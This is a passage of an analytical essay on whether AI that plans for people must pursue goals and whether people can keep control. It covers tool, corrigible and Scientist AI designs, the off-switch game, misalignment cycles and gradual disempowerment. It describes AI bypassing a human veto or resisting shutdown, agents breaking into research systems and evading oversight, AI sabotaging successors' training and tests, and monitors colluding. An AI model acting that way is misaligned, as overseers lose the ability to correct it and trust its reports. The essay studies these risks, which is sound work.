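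Official approval also doesn't guarantee that a person made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which AI agents advised people on research decisions and secretly favoured one option. The participants chose that option 86% of the time, but Pistillo and colleagues don't report how often they would have chosen it anyway. The agents may have had little influence if it was the obvious choice, but if the options were equally attractive, the result is alarming, because the agents would have made most of the decisions while the participants kept their formal authority.

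No company reports letting AI choose its aims. Trumpler and colleagues describe several scales of AI independence, in which a person still owns the goal at every level. At the highest levels, though, the agent takes over interpreting the goal, so a company that makes broad enough requests could accidentally let the agent choose some of its aims, and the figures above would not show this.

### Could the companies take it back?

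There is little evidence about whether people could still take this work back. In a survey described in OpenAI's November update, researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, and people might choose differently if they were real. Still, the answers suggest that losing the agents would seriously harm a team's work but not stop it.

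The alternatives to using agents may be getting worse. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix technical problems. Attendance has fallen as researchers take those problems to agents instead, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. That team now works on other improvements and may still have its expertise, but new researchers have one fewer place to learn from a person. If enough teams did the same, OpenAI would find it harder to stop relying on agents.

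OpenAI did take some control back in the summer of 2026. After discovering on 20 July that agents had broken into its research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it restricted the use of Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power researchers gave to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by a further 59.2%.

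So the company could stop using its best model for much of its work when it had a strong enough reason. But researchers made up about 85% of the reduction by shifting their computing power to other AI models. No one has reported what would happen if a leading AI company tried to work without any agents for a month. Until a company tries this, the evidence best supports calling most of this delegation. Checking seems closest to handover, because people could no longer do it at anything like the present volume.

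## Does the AI itself have to pursue goals?

According to premise 4, anything that plans for people will itself pursue goals. Shah noticed a gap in the usual economic argument for this. People use AI to get results, so a person and an AI together have to pursue a goal, but the AI alone may not have to. Suppose the shipping company's manager wants her ships to arrive on time and uses software that only forecasts the weather. Together they pursue her goal, but the software would give the same forecast if she wanted the ships to arrive late.

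Shah also distinguishes the claim that mathematics requires a superintelligent AI to have goals from the claim that it would have them only because people build it that way. If the first claim were true, there would be no point in looking for a superintelligent AI without goals. If the second is true, better designs or different incentives could make premise 4 false.

### Does intelligence require goals?

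The mathematical claim relies on *coherence arguments*, which generalise from cases like the impatient woman who lost $5.50 to a trader. Under standard assumptions, you can be sure of avoiding such losses only if you act as though you were maximising expected utility. A superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't let traders exploit it, so it seems it must maximise expected utility and therefore have a goal.

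Shah replies that these arguments apply only to something that already has preferences. A program can choose its actions by a fixed rule, without comparing their consequences. No trader can leave such a program worse off, because no result is better or worse for it. Saying that an AI maximises *some* utility function also means very little because, as a reader of Shah's post pointed out, even a rock does so if its utility function rewards obeying the laws of physics.

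An AI that already had some weak goals might still become more goal-directed by noticing and removing its own inconsistencies. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace accepts that there is some pressure in this direction but points out that nobody knows how strong it is. The repairs can also fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges and pears inconsistently, so it decides to like them equally. It now likes bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so a trader could exploit it as easily as before. Grace guesses that most repairs would do better than this one.

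People and some animals are the only highly intelligent things we know of, and they pursue goals. Shah considers this weak evidence about AI, because evolution made all of them and engineers work differently. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that evolved creatures have lasting drives and protect themselves because genes that produced such behaviour spread. The "goals" of software, he says, are narrow, temporary targets, and a language model does nothing unless someone prompts it. This is a good reason not to expect an AI to crave power as some people do, but premise 4 doesn't require cravings. If the manager types in a target and the AI searches for ways to reach it, and finds another way when the first is blocked, it is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters for planning, even if it forgets the target an hour later.

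So mathematics doesn't establish premise 4. Shah still thinks a superintelligent AI would quite likely have goals by default, because goal-directed AI is an efficient way to get results.

### Leaving the goal with people

Shah and others have suggested several designs in which people, rather than the AI, hold the long-term goal. One is a *corrigible* AI, which lets its principals correct it, redirect it or switch it off.

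| Design | Who holds the long-term goal | How far ahead the AI plans | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The user | As far as the question requires | Speed, and whatever the AI could learn by acting |
| AI that works from daily instructions | Whoever writes the instructions | One day | Plans that pay off later, unless a person thinks of them |
| AI that imitates people | The people it imitates | As far as they do | Ideas those people wouldn't have had |
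| Corrigible agent | Its principals | Any period, until they interrupt | Good results that mistaken corrections prevent |
| Separate AI services | Whoever combines the services | One limited task | Close coordination between tasks |
| Scientist AI | The user | It predicts but doesn't plan | Direct action |

With tool AI, the user sets the goal, but the machine still does the planning. Karnofsky's tool calculates the best action before displaying it, and Gwern warns that a very capable tool could come across dangerous methods during this search. The user sees only a summary, which might present a plan as favorably as possible or omit a drawback. For example, a tool might recommend a cheap ship charter without mentioning that the owner's insurance excludes the waters the ship will cross, because nobody told it to include insurance.

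An AI that works from daily instructions can miss actions whose benefits take longer than a day to outweigh their costs. Suppose a ship's engine needs a $50,000 repair that would save $3,000 of fuel every day for a month. An AI that counts only today's costs and savings will put off the repair each morning, and after 30 days the company will have wasted $90,000 on fuel. The manager can prevent this by ordering the repair, but then she has done the long-term planning herself. If she asks a second AI for a monthly plan and copies each day's instructions from it, an AI is doing the long-term planning again. Shah doesn't claim that planning for a single day would be safe, since a very powerful AI could do a great deal in that time.

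Dai objected that an imitator can't predict what a goal-directed person would do in a new situation unless it reasons towards her goal as she would. If so, an AI that imitates the manager well will be about as goal-directed as she is. But whereas a more capable manager gets better at reaching her goals, a more capable imitator only gets better at copying her, so it won't surprise her with a better idea. Shah's example of what would be lost is move 37, a famously original move by AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He suggests that an AI could get around this by learning how people reason and then doing it for much longer than they have time for, such as by spending the equivalent of a year on each voyage.

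A corrigible agent may lose the least, because it can plan years ahead and find its own methods as long as it stops when told to. But nobody knows how to build one reliably. Dai doubts that there is a general theory of corrigibility to discover. He thinks researchers might one day use the existing theory of agents with fixed goals to prove that a particular agent is safe. Shah would also like such proofs, but he doesn't think there is time to wait for them, and he expects that a less formal solution could be good enough.

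In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposes replacing a single general agent with many separate services. He applies this to the worry that an AI told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. He argues that different AI systems could handle the many tasks involved in curing cancer, such as modelling cells, designing experiments, managing projects, allocating funds and treating patients. People would still approve trials and budgets, as laws and institutions already require. No service would have the task of bringing about a particular state of the world, and developers would tend to remove any activity outside a service's task because it would waste resources.

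But a series of short tasks can achieve a long-term goal. In Shah's version of this design, one service spends an hour producing a plan, and another spends an hour carrying out the next step and leaves instructions for the one after. A thousand such steps could build and run a shipping line, even though no service had a time horizon longer than an hour. The goal would be in the written plan. People would keep control of it only if they read the instructions between steps and could change them, which takes time that competitors may not spend.

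*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more recent proposal, the *Scientist AI*. One part would produce theories that might explain the data, and the other would answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by how likely each theory is. Suppose a ship keeps losing power, and the AI assigns a 70% chance to bad fuel and a 30% chance to a faulty sensor. The ship has a 20% chance of losing power on its next voyage if the fuel is bad, and a 5% chance if the sensor is faulty. The AI would put the overall chance at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 15.5%, rather than relying only on the likelier theory.

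Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world, because people react to its answers. A forecast that a port will be congested sends ships elsewhere, and a forecast that a candidate will win may help her win. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the AI to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. That would remove any reason to choose a forecast for its effects. They also expect a Scientist AI to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because training would bring it closer to a single correct solution. They support this research plan with arguments rather than results from a finished system.

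Scientist AI would be most useful if it could design experiments without pursuing discoveries, as Bengio and colleagues think it could. It could also supervise agents. In the ship's case, people at the company could forbid its booking agent to approve any voyage with more than a 10% chance of losing power, and the Scientist AI's estimate of 15.5% would block this one. But the company would still be using an agent, so the design makes premise 4 less dangerous without making it false.

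People could also turn the Scientist AI's answers into plans by asking it which action would score highest and then taking that action, like the manager who follows every recommendation of Karnofsky's tool. Shah noted that the same could happen even with programs that only prove statements.

### Can a tool do everything an agent can?

Gwern argues that these restrictions are bound to reduce performance, because an agent can always work as a tool by only answering questions, and can do better than a tool when other actions help. Gwern calls this a trivial proof but adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and has to care about results far enough ahead for early experiments to be worthwhile.

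This is convincing about what an agent can achieve, but it doesn't follow that people should prefer an agent. More options can't hurt someone who chooses well by her own standards, but they can hurt the people she chooses for. A club may do better with a treasurer who can only recommend payments than with one who can make them, even if both are equally good with money, because members don't have to trust the first as much. An AI that can't act may be worth having for the same reason.

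Gwern's less obvious claim is that acting makes AI more intelligent, because an AI that chooses what to look at learns faster. Suppose a fault entered one of 1,000 successive versions of the company's booking software and remained in every later one. A program that sees each result before choosing the next version to test can halve the possibilities each time and find the first faulty version in ten tests. A program that has to list all its tests in advance needs 999 to be certain of finding it. Gwern sees the same advantage throughout AI, in programs that choose which parts of an image to examine, which examples to train on, or how long to think about a question.

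In this example, though, the program's aim is narrow and ends when it finds the fault. A person could also run the ten tests it chose. So the advantage of choosing what to learn implies that forbidding every kind of choice would make AI perform much worse, but not that an AI needs broad or lasting goals.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a partly different answer to Gwern. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and doesn't insist that people stay involved in every decision. But he thinks tools and agents will specialise, because training a model to predict fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first ChatGPT, as an "intelligence forklift". By his account, 99.9% of the computing power went into training it to predict text, and a light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. On this view,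 a superintelligent agent could be mostly a tool, with a small part directing it.

If Barak is right, people might be able to inspect or replace the directing part separately from the rest of the system. But we still wouldn't know how dangerous that part would be, because even a small part can control what the whole system does. The boundary between the directing part and the rest may also be blurred, since Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

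In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a tool might itself recommend removing the restriction. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources she has, the tool may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. The smarter the tool, the better this plan is. The change could be a side effect of a complicated plan, or the plan could have her consult the tool so often that it effectively makes her decisions.

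The tool doesn't need to want anything for this to happen, despite his title. A search for the highest-scoring plan could find this one the way a route planner finds a motorway. One commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that it could stop and still have suggested a plan that turns it into an agent. The commenter also observed that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. That's true, but Google Maps considers only roads, and the argument applies to tools that can consider changes to themselves and to how people use them. Somebody also has to accept the plan, so careful users could refuse it. Armstrong presents the argument as fairly weak. It's more worrying when combined with premise 3b, because a user whose competitors have agents might gladly accept the plan.

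### Long tasks

People may also expect AI to have goals because they want it to do long tasks. An AI that ran a company for five years would have to remember in December why it had opened an office in March, and pass up profitable distractions. This seems to require persistently pursuing a goal.

Shah doubted that the usual training methods would produce such an AI. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens the ones that score well. Training an AI chief executive this way, with 1,000 attempts of five years each, would take 5,000 years of experience running companies. He therefore expected developers to need another method, which might not produce an AI with long-term goals. Grace adds that people seldom plan a century ahead, so they have little economic reason to train an AI that does.

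These doubts concern what a single AI model would learn. A long task does seem to require persistence somewhere, but a written plan can provide it, as in Shah's chain of hour-long services. Similarly, a company can finish a canal over thirty years even if it replaces its whole staff along the way. If the plan and the AI together respond to setbacks by finding new ways forward, people who want to stop them face much the same problem as with one long-lived agent. That problem might be easier to solve, since people can read and edit a written plan more easily than they can inspect an AI model.

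### How much goal-directedness would people choose?

Grace thinks there is a wide range between an AI with goals and one without. At one end is an ordinary thermostat. A more capable one might open and close the windows, and a far more capable one might renovate the house, influence the culture and build a mining empire, all to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Near the ordinary thermostat's end, she imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it would never look for a new way to do so or tend to become more consistent.

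Buyers have reasons to prefer AI near the middle of this range. They want AI to work out for itself how to reach an objective, since otherwise a person has to. But if AI that pursues its objective too single-mindedly tends to do harm, it will also cause smaller problems that its owners notice, and they will pay less for it. Grace observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that buyers would still choose more goal-directedness than is good for society as a whole, because some of the harm would fall on others.

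Critics of Grace answer that what matters is whether an AI reliably gets a result, not what goes on inside it. A machine can tidy a house by following a list of rules because people already know how to tidy. Nobody could write rules for curing a disease that no doctor can cure, so an AI that cured it would have to find a new method. Rivalry also makes objectives harder over time. A political party might win one election with an AI that places advertisements well, but once the other party has the same AI, the first party needs one that can beat an opponent whose advertisements are also well placed. So people will want AI that searches for unfamiliar ways to succeed, and some of those ways may have side effects nobody wants.

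This answer is convincing for the hardest objectives, which are the ones people would most want a superintelligent AI for. Grace's argument still largely holds for ordinary work. Most of the shipping company's bookings don't need a new idea, so the company could use a predictable system for them and keep a more inventive one for its hardest problems.

Grace also points out that an AI agent has to outperform a person with equally good tools, not just an unaided person. She gives three reasons it might. Developers may find it impossible to make a tool as capable as the agent without producing another agent. An agent can keep the final goal in view at every step, whereas several tools each do one part of the job. Finally, people use their own abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, because other shoppers don't bother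 to get out a calculator. That skill gives no such advantage in choosing a mortgage, because anyone will use a calculator for that. Grace therefore suspects that the agent's lead will be smallest for large, important decisions. She adds that even when an agent and a person with tools perform equally well, people have a reason to avoid the agent, because they can't yet verify its goals.

Drexler reaches a similar conclusion about competition. He accepts that it will push people to let AI control missiles and fast trading. But he sees little pressure to give AI control of strategy, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People can take their time choosing a strategy even if it must be carried out quickly. American officials, for example, have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a retaliatory attack at very short notice.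 He argues that as AI improves, letting it decide instead of advise would bring shrinking benefits and growing risks, so senior people will choose to keep their authority.

His proposal also suggests a way for people to keep their aims. The AI could remove only the options that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. Suppose one strategy would earn the shipping company $10 million a year and abandon the small island port, another would earn $9 million and keep the port, and a third would earn $8 million and abandon it. The AI can safely discard the third, because the first earns more and is no worse for the island. The AI would leave the directors to decide whether keeping the port is worth $1 million a year.

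In practice, there may be thousands of strategies that differ in dozens of ways, and few will be worse than another in every respect. If the AI chooses which ones to show the directors, it has already made much of the decision. Drexler also suggests that a leader in a hurry could scan a list of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". That would be fast, but choosing by gut between plans she hasn't had time to understand would do little to check them. His argument is therefore more convincing about why people would want to keep final approval than about whether it would give them much control.

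### The off-switch game

Final approval also depends on the AI waiting for it. Even a robot with no survival instinct has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

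In the game, the AI has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, which counts as disabling the switch. It can turn itself off. Or it can propose the plan to a person and wait for her to allow it or switch the AI off. The AI aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure whether the plan is good for her.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it's worth −10. Turning itself off is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth:

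0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good plan and blocks the bad one, so asking her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she instead makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, asking her is worth:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 when *e* is below 0.4, so the AI should ask her if she makes mistakes less than 40% of the time. But if the AI becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should ask only if she makes mistakes less than 5% of the time.

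| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking someone who never errs | Error rate above which the AI shouldn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

With these payoffs, the AI should ask a person only if that person is wrong less often than the AI expects its own plan to be wrong. Suppose a manager errs one time in ten. When the AI is 60% confident in its plan, asking her is worth 5 and acting without asking is worth 2. At 95% confidence, asking is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so the AI has a reason to bypass her even though her judgment hasn't gotten worse. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to hand over planning and keep a veto, because the AI's confidence, if it's justified, both makes a handover attractive and weakens the AI's reason to defer.

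Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler probably doesn't. A superintelligent AI might come to see most adults in a similar way.

Two later papers refine this result. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI that is too sure of what people want, and knows they are irrational, may refuse to let them switch it off, but one that is too unsure will ask so often that it's hardly useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person communicates what she wants to the AI. The AI never disables the switch if she reasons perfectly, but if her reasoning is limited, it will leave the switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about what she wants, and even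 that may not be enough.

The game assumes that the AI already aims at what is good for the person, which is much of what anyone trying to build a safe AI wants to achieve. It also assumes that the AI describes its plan honestly, that the person understands the plan well enough for her answer to be informative, and that the AI correctly estimates both its own reliability and hers. Finally, it assumes that there is only one decision and that waiting does not reduce the plan's value. If waiting did reduce it, the AI would defer less. At 95% confidence, even a perfect judge adds only 0.5 to the value of the plan, so the AI would have no reason to ask if the delay reduced that value by more than 0.5.

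The calculation above also gives the person the same error rate for every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are kinder to her, and assume she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the chance that she allows a plan worth *U* to her is:

1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

Here β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, she wrongly blocks a plan worth +10 about 27% of the time, but one worth +100 only about once in 22,000 times. Such a drop in errors is reasonable for someone choosing between a good and a terrible restaurant, but less so for a director who has to approve a strategy she can't follow, since high stakes don't help her understand it.

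Even a very knowledgeable AI might continue to defer to people, because the AI in the game can be unsure about what they want as well as about facts. It might become almost certain that ice will close a strait without knowing whether the company would rather lose $1 million a year or abandon the island port. If it stayed uncertain about such preferences, it would have a reason to let the directors choose the aims even after it stopped consulting them about routes. However, it would also learn about their preferences by watching what they chose, so this protection might weaken over the years.

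The AI in the game aims to give a person what she wants, which Shah places between having a fixed goal of its own and having no goal at all. When the person changes her mind, the AI changes what it does, unlike a machine with a fixed target. But this works only if the AI interprets her behaviour correctly. If it consistently misread her, it would learn the wrong goal and might be very sure of it. An earlier approach, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss, tried to make an AI with an ordinary fixed goal willing to be switched off. At best, this made the AI indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off, so it was of little use to people who wanted it to work until told to stop.

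### How companies build and use AI in 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 combine several of these designs. Companies first train a language model to predict text, most of which people wrote, so at this stage it mainly imitates. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as training through goal-seeking behaviour. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to other software and run it repeatedly until it finishes a task. The goal usually comes in a written request, and a different request would give the same model a different goal.

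Drexler foresaw some of this. AI companies run large numbers of agents, many of them for one limited task, and Boudry quotes a later essay in which Drexler describes systems that have no lasting identity and start up dozens of models as needed. But Drexler's report appeared in early 2019, before general-purpose language models became the basis of most AI products. The agents are now often copies of one general model with different instructions, rather than separately built specialists. This makes it easier for companies to give an agent a broader task without building anything new. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, still finds Drexler's idea of an ecology of AI systems, instead of a single system, useful. He expects the internet to become such an ecology, with people, agents and simpler programs all competing in it.

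Boudry is right that a language model does nothing until something prompts it, but this is little protection when people prompt agents all day or write software that prompts them automatically. One of his readers replied that agents now pursue goals for about an hour at a time, and that this period is growing quickly. Another said that in the attack on Hugging Face, the agents spent a weekend moving their operations between online services without human direction. If so, they kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, though no one had given them a drive to survive.

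The people who use these systems can still decide how long a goal lasts. An instruction like "Book a berth in Singapore for the ninth" is finished once the agent has the berth, but "Keep our ships full" has no end point. A manager who types the second instruction and sets the software to run every morning has given the system a long-term goal, even if each run lasts only a few minutes and the model retains nothing from the day before.

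## What could go wrong if AI does the planning?

Suppose the shipping company lets AI plan its routes, purchases and strategy, and ten years later the directors regret it. The AI may have pursued an aim they never gave it. Or it may have done as they asked, while they lost the ability to judge its plans. Perhaps the plans were good, but businesses and governments no longer needed ordinary people and so had less reason to look after them. The AI may also have changed what the directors wanted, or let them profit from things they would have been ashamed to order. These problems need different remedies. Better alignment would stop the AI from pursuing its own aims, but it wouldn't restore the directors' skills or make their former employees needed again.

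### The AI has other goals

A planner with the wrong goal is especially dangerous because it also influences who could correct it. Suppose the directors want a healthy company, but training has left the AI aiming at high reported profits. It could raise this year's figure by proposing to postpone repairs and to move losses to a subsidiary whose accounts few people read. A careful auditor might notice, which gives the AI an instrumental reason to recommend a cheaper one. All three proposals would look like ordinary business to the directors, and the AI wouldn't have to break any rules. In 2026, agents at the leading AI companies exceeded their authority, though people were able to contain the damage.

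An AI whose goals conflict with people's might still bargain rather than fight, as companies and countries with opposed interests usually do, because fighting wastes resources that both sides could use. But bargaining can fail when the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning control of some resource, while people think they have a 50% chance. Each side will refuse a share worth less than it expects to get by fighting. If fighting destroyed nothing, their demands would add up to 149% of the resource. They can agree only if both expect fighting to destroy about a third of it or more, since two-thirds of 149% is roughly 100%. An AI that already does the planning may not need to fight or bargain, since people carry out what it proposes.

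The problem could also spread from one AI to the next. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle" at companies that use AI to build its successors. A misaligned agent could tamper with the next model's training data, slow down alignment research, or sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. Developers would then deploy the successor believing it was safe, and it could do the same to its own successor with greater skill. The tests are already unreliable. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish a company's normal models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, and AI increasingly recognises when someone is testing it.

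How bad the cycle gets depends largely on how often people break it. Suppose an aligned AI has a 2% chance of producing a misaligned successor by accident, and a misaligned AI always produces another one unless people notice and correct the fault. If the first AI is aligned, the chance that its twentieth successor is misaligned would be:

| Share of misaligned successors that people catch and correct | Chance that the twentieth successor is misaligned |
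|---|---|
| Half | 4% |
| One in 20 | 22% |
| None | 33% |

Without corrections, the chance rises towards certainty with each generation. If people correct half the cases, it settles at about 4%.

Aligned AI could make such corrections more common, because it could examine its successor more thoroughly than people can and warn them of any problems. This is a good reason to get the early generations right, but AI oversight is less reassuring once something has gone wrong. An AI that checks a close relative may have the same blind spots, and Pistillo and colleagues add that monitors might collude with the agents they watch. If an AI reported no problems, people also couldn't tell from the report alone whether it was aligned and had found none or was misaligned and hiding them.

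### People can no longer check

Even if the AI has no hidden aims, it will make mistakes, and people may become unable to find them, partly because there is too much to review. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 alerts. Anthropic has reported a rate of about 50 reviews a week, at which its staff would need 100 weeks to read them all. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents would keep working in the meantime.

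More abstract plans are also harder to judge. A manager can check a berth booking by calling the port, but to judge a decision to leave the grain trade, she would have to know how the company would have done if it had stayed, and the consequences might take ten years to appear. Pistillo and colleagues expect a similar problem once AI sets research priorities as well as doing research. People may then lose track of both which goals it is pursuing and how it pursues them.

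Finally, people lose skills they don't practise. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen, and from then on they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

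Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. This is a drop of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small or very large. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

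Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed during those six months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, longer-term trends and differences between patients as possible explanations. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have mainly missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas are rare, and a modest change could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

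A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
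|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably better or worse at the end than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people work unaided again. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't measurably help them. The inexperienced ones had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

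Other results are also encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, although the study included only six doctors. A loss of skill can also be worth accepting. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If unaided doctors get 6 points worse, a clinic still finds more adenomas overall than it would without AI, as long as it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations (6/14.1). That figure could be too low, because doctors who worked both with and without AI during those trials may have done worse than usual without it, which would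 exaggerate the AI's benefit.

These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only helped them spot abnormalities. A manager who stops planning voyages, by contrast, loses practice at every part of the job, and may have no successor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people and companies will stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it. If so, we could run out of human planners before AI is good enough to take over.

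People already depend on experts they can't check. A minister who can't redo the calculations for a bridge can ask a second engineer, and if the bridge collapses, everyone will know that the first was wrong. AI that plans shipping routes is similar, because late ships are easy to notice. AI that plans strategy is less like this, because strategic failures are slow and ambiguous. The second opinion also needs to be independent. Two independent checkers who each miss one fault in ten will both miss only one in 100, but if they are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, they will both miss one in ten.

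### Nobody needs people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence even if every AI did what its principals intended. In this scenario, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. In their view, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people to run them. They think most of us underestimate how much this dependence matters because we have never lived without it.

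People can buy coffee mainly because somebody needs their work and pays them for it. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and businesses would lose much of their reason to produce what people want.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 and people receive 60 of that. AI then makes the economy ten times larger, but people's share falls from 60% to 10%, and the rest is spent on expanding AI-run businesses. People now receive 100, so they are richer, but they have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer afford what they need. If competition from those businesses made land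 and energy ten times more expensive, people could buy only a sixth as much of them as before, despite their higher income.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. They compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens as long as it pays the army and the elite. Even a dictator needs police officers to obey him, and automating the police would remove the risk that they refuse.

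A cultural belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to disappear, because no believers are left to pass it on. If AI systems produced and passed on most stories, arguments and advice, such a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed the people who encountered it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these three systems can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence passes between them whether or not it benefits people. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying, and some on making AI advisers and companions seem normal. The government now gets more of its tax from that company and less from workers, so it has a reason to relax the rules. Looser rules let the company replace more people, and customers who have grown used to AI object less. Competitive pressure on companies and countries adds to this loop, which can produce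 its result without anyone intending it.

Attempts to break the loop can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who once funded the government would depend on it for their living, and it would gain leverage over them that they once had over it. If it regulated culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they hear and think. Giving voters more direct control would weaken the government's hold, but AI-driven media could then shape policy by influencing what voters want.

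This argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its strength. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote and because workers expect to grow old. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich from oil, though it was already one before it found the oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. Legal rights can evidently protect people the economy doesn't need. But in both cases many people were still working, paying taxes and staffing the courts, and no society has tested whether those rights would last if hardly anyone did.

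Owners seem safer than workers because the profits of AI companies legally belong to them, and they could spend those profits on things people want. But most people own little, and companies that pay out their profits may grow more slowly than those that reinvest. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

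Aligned AI could warn people that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of the other AI systems. But an AI aligned with a company tries to do what the company intends, which may include employing fewer people. A warning also wouldn't solve the problem of how a country can stop when its rivals carry on. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

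### The AI changes what people want

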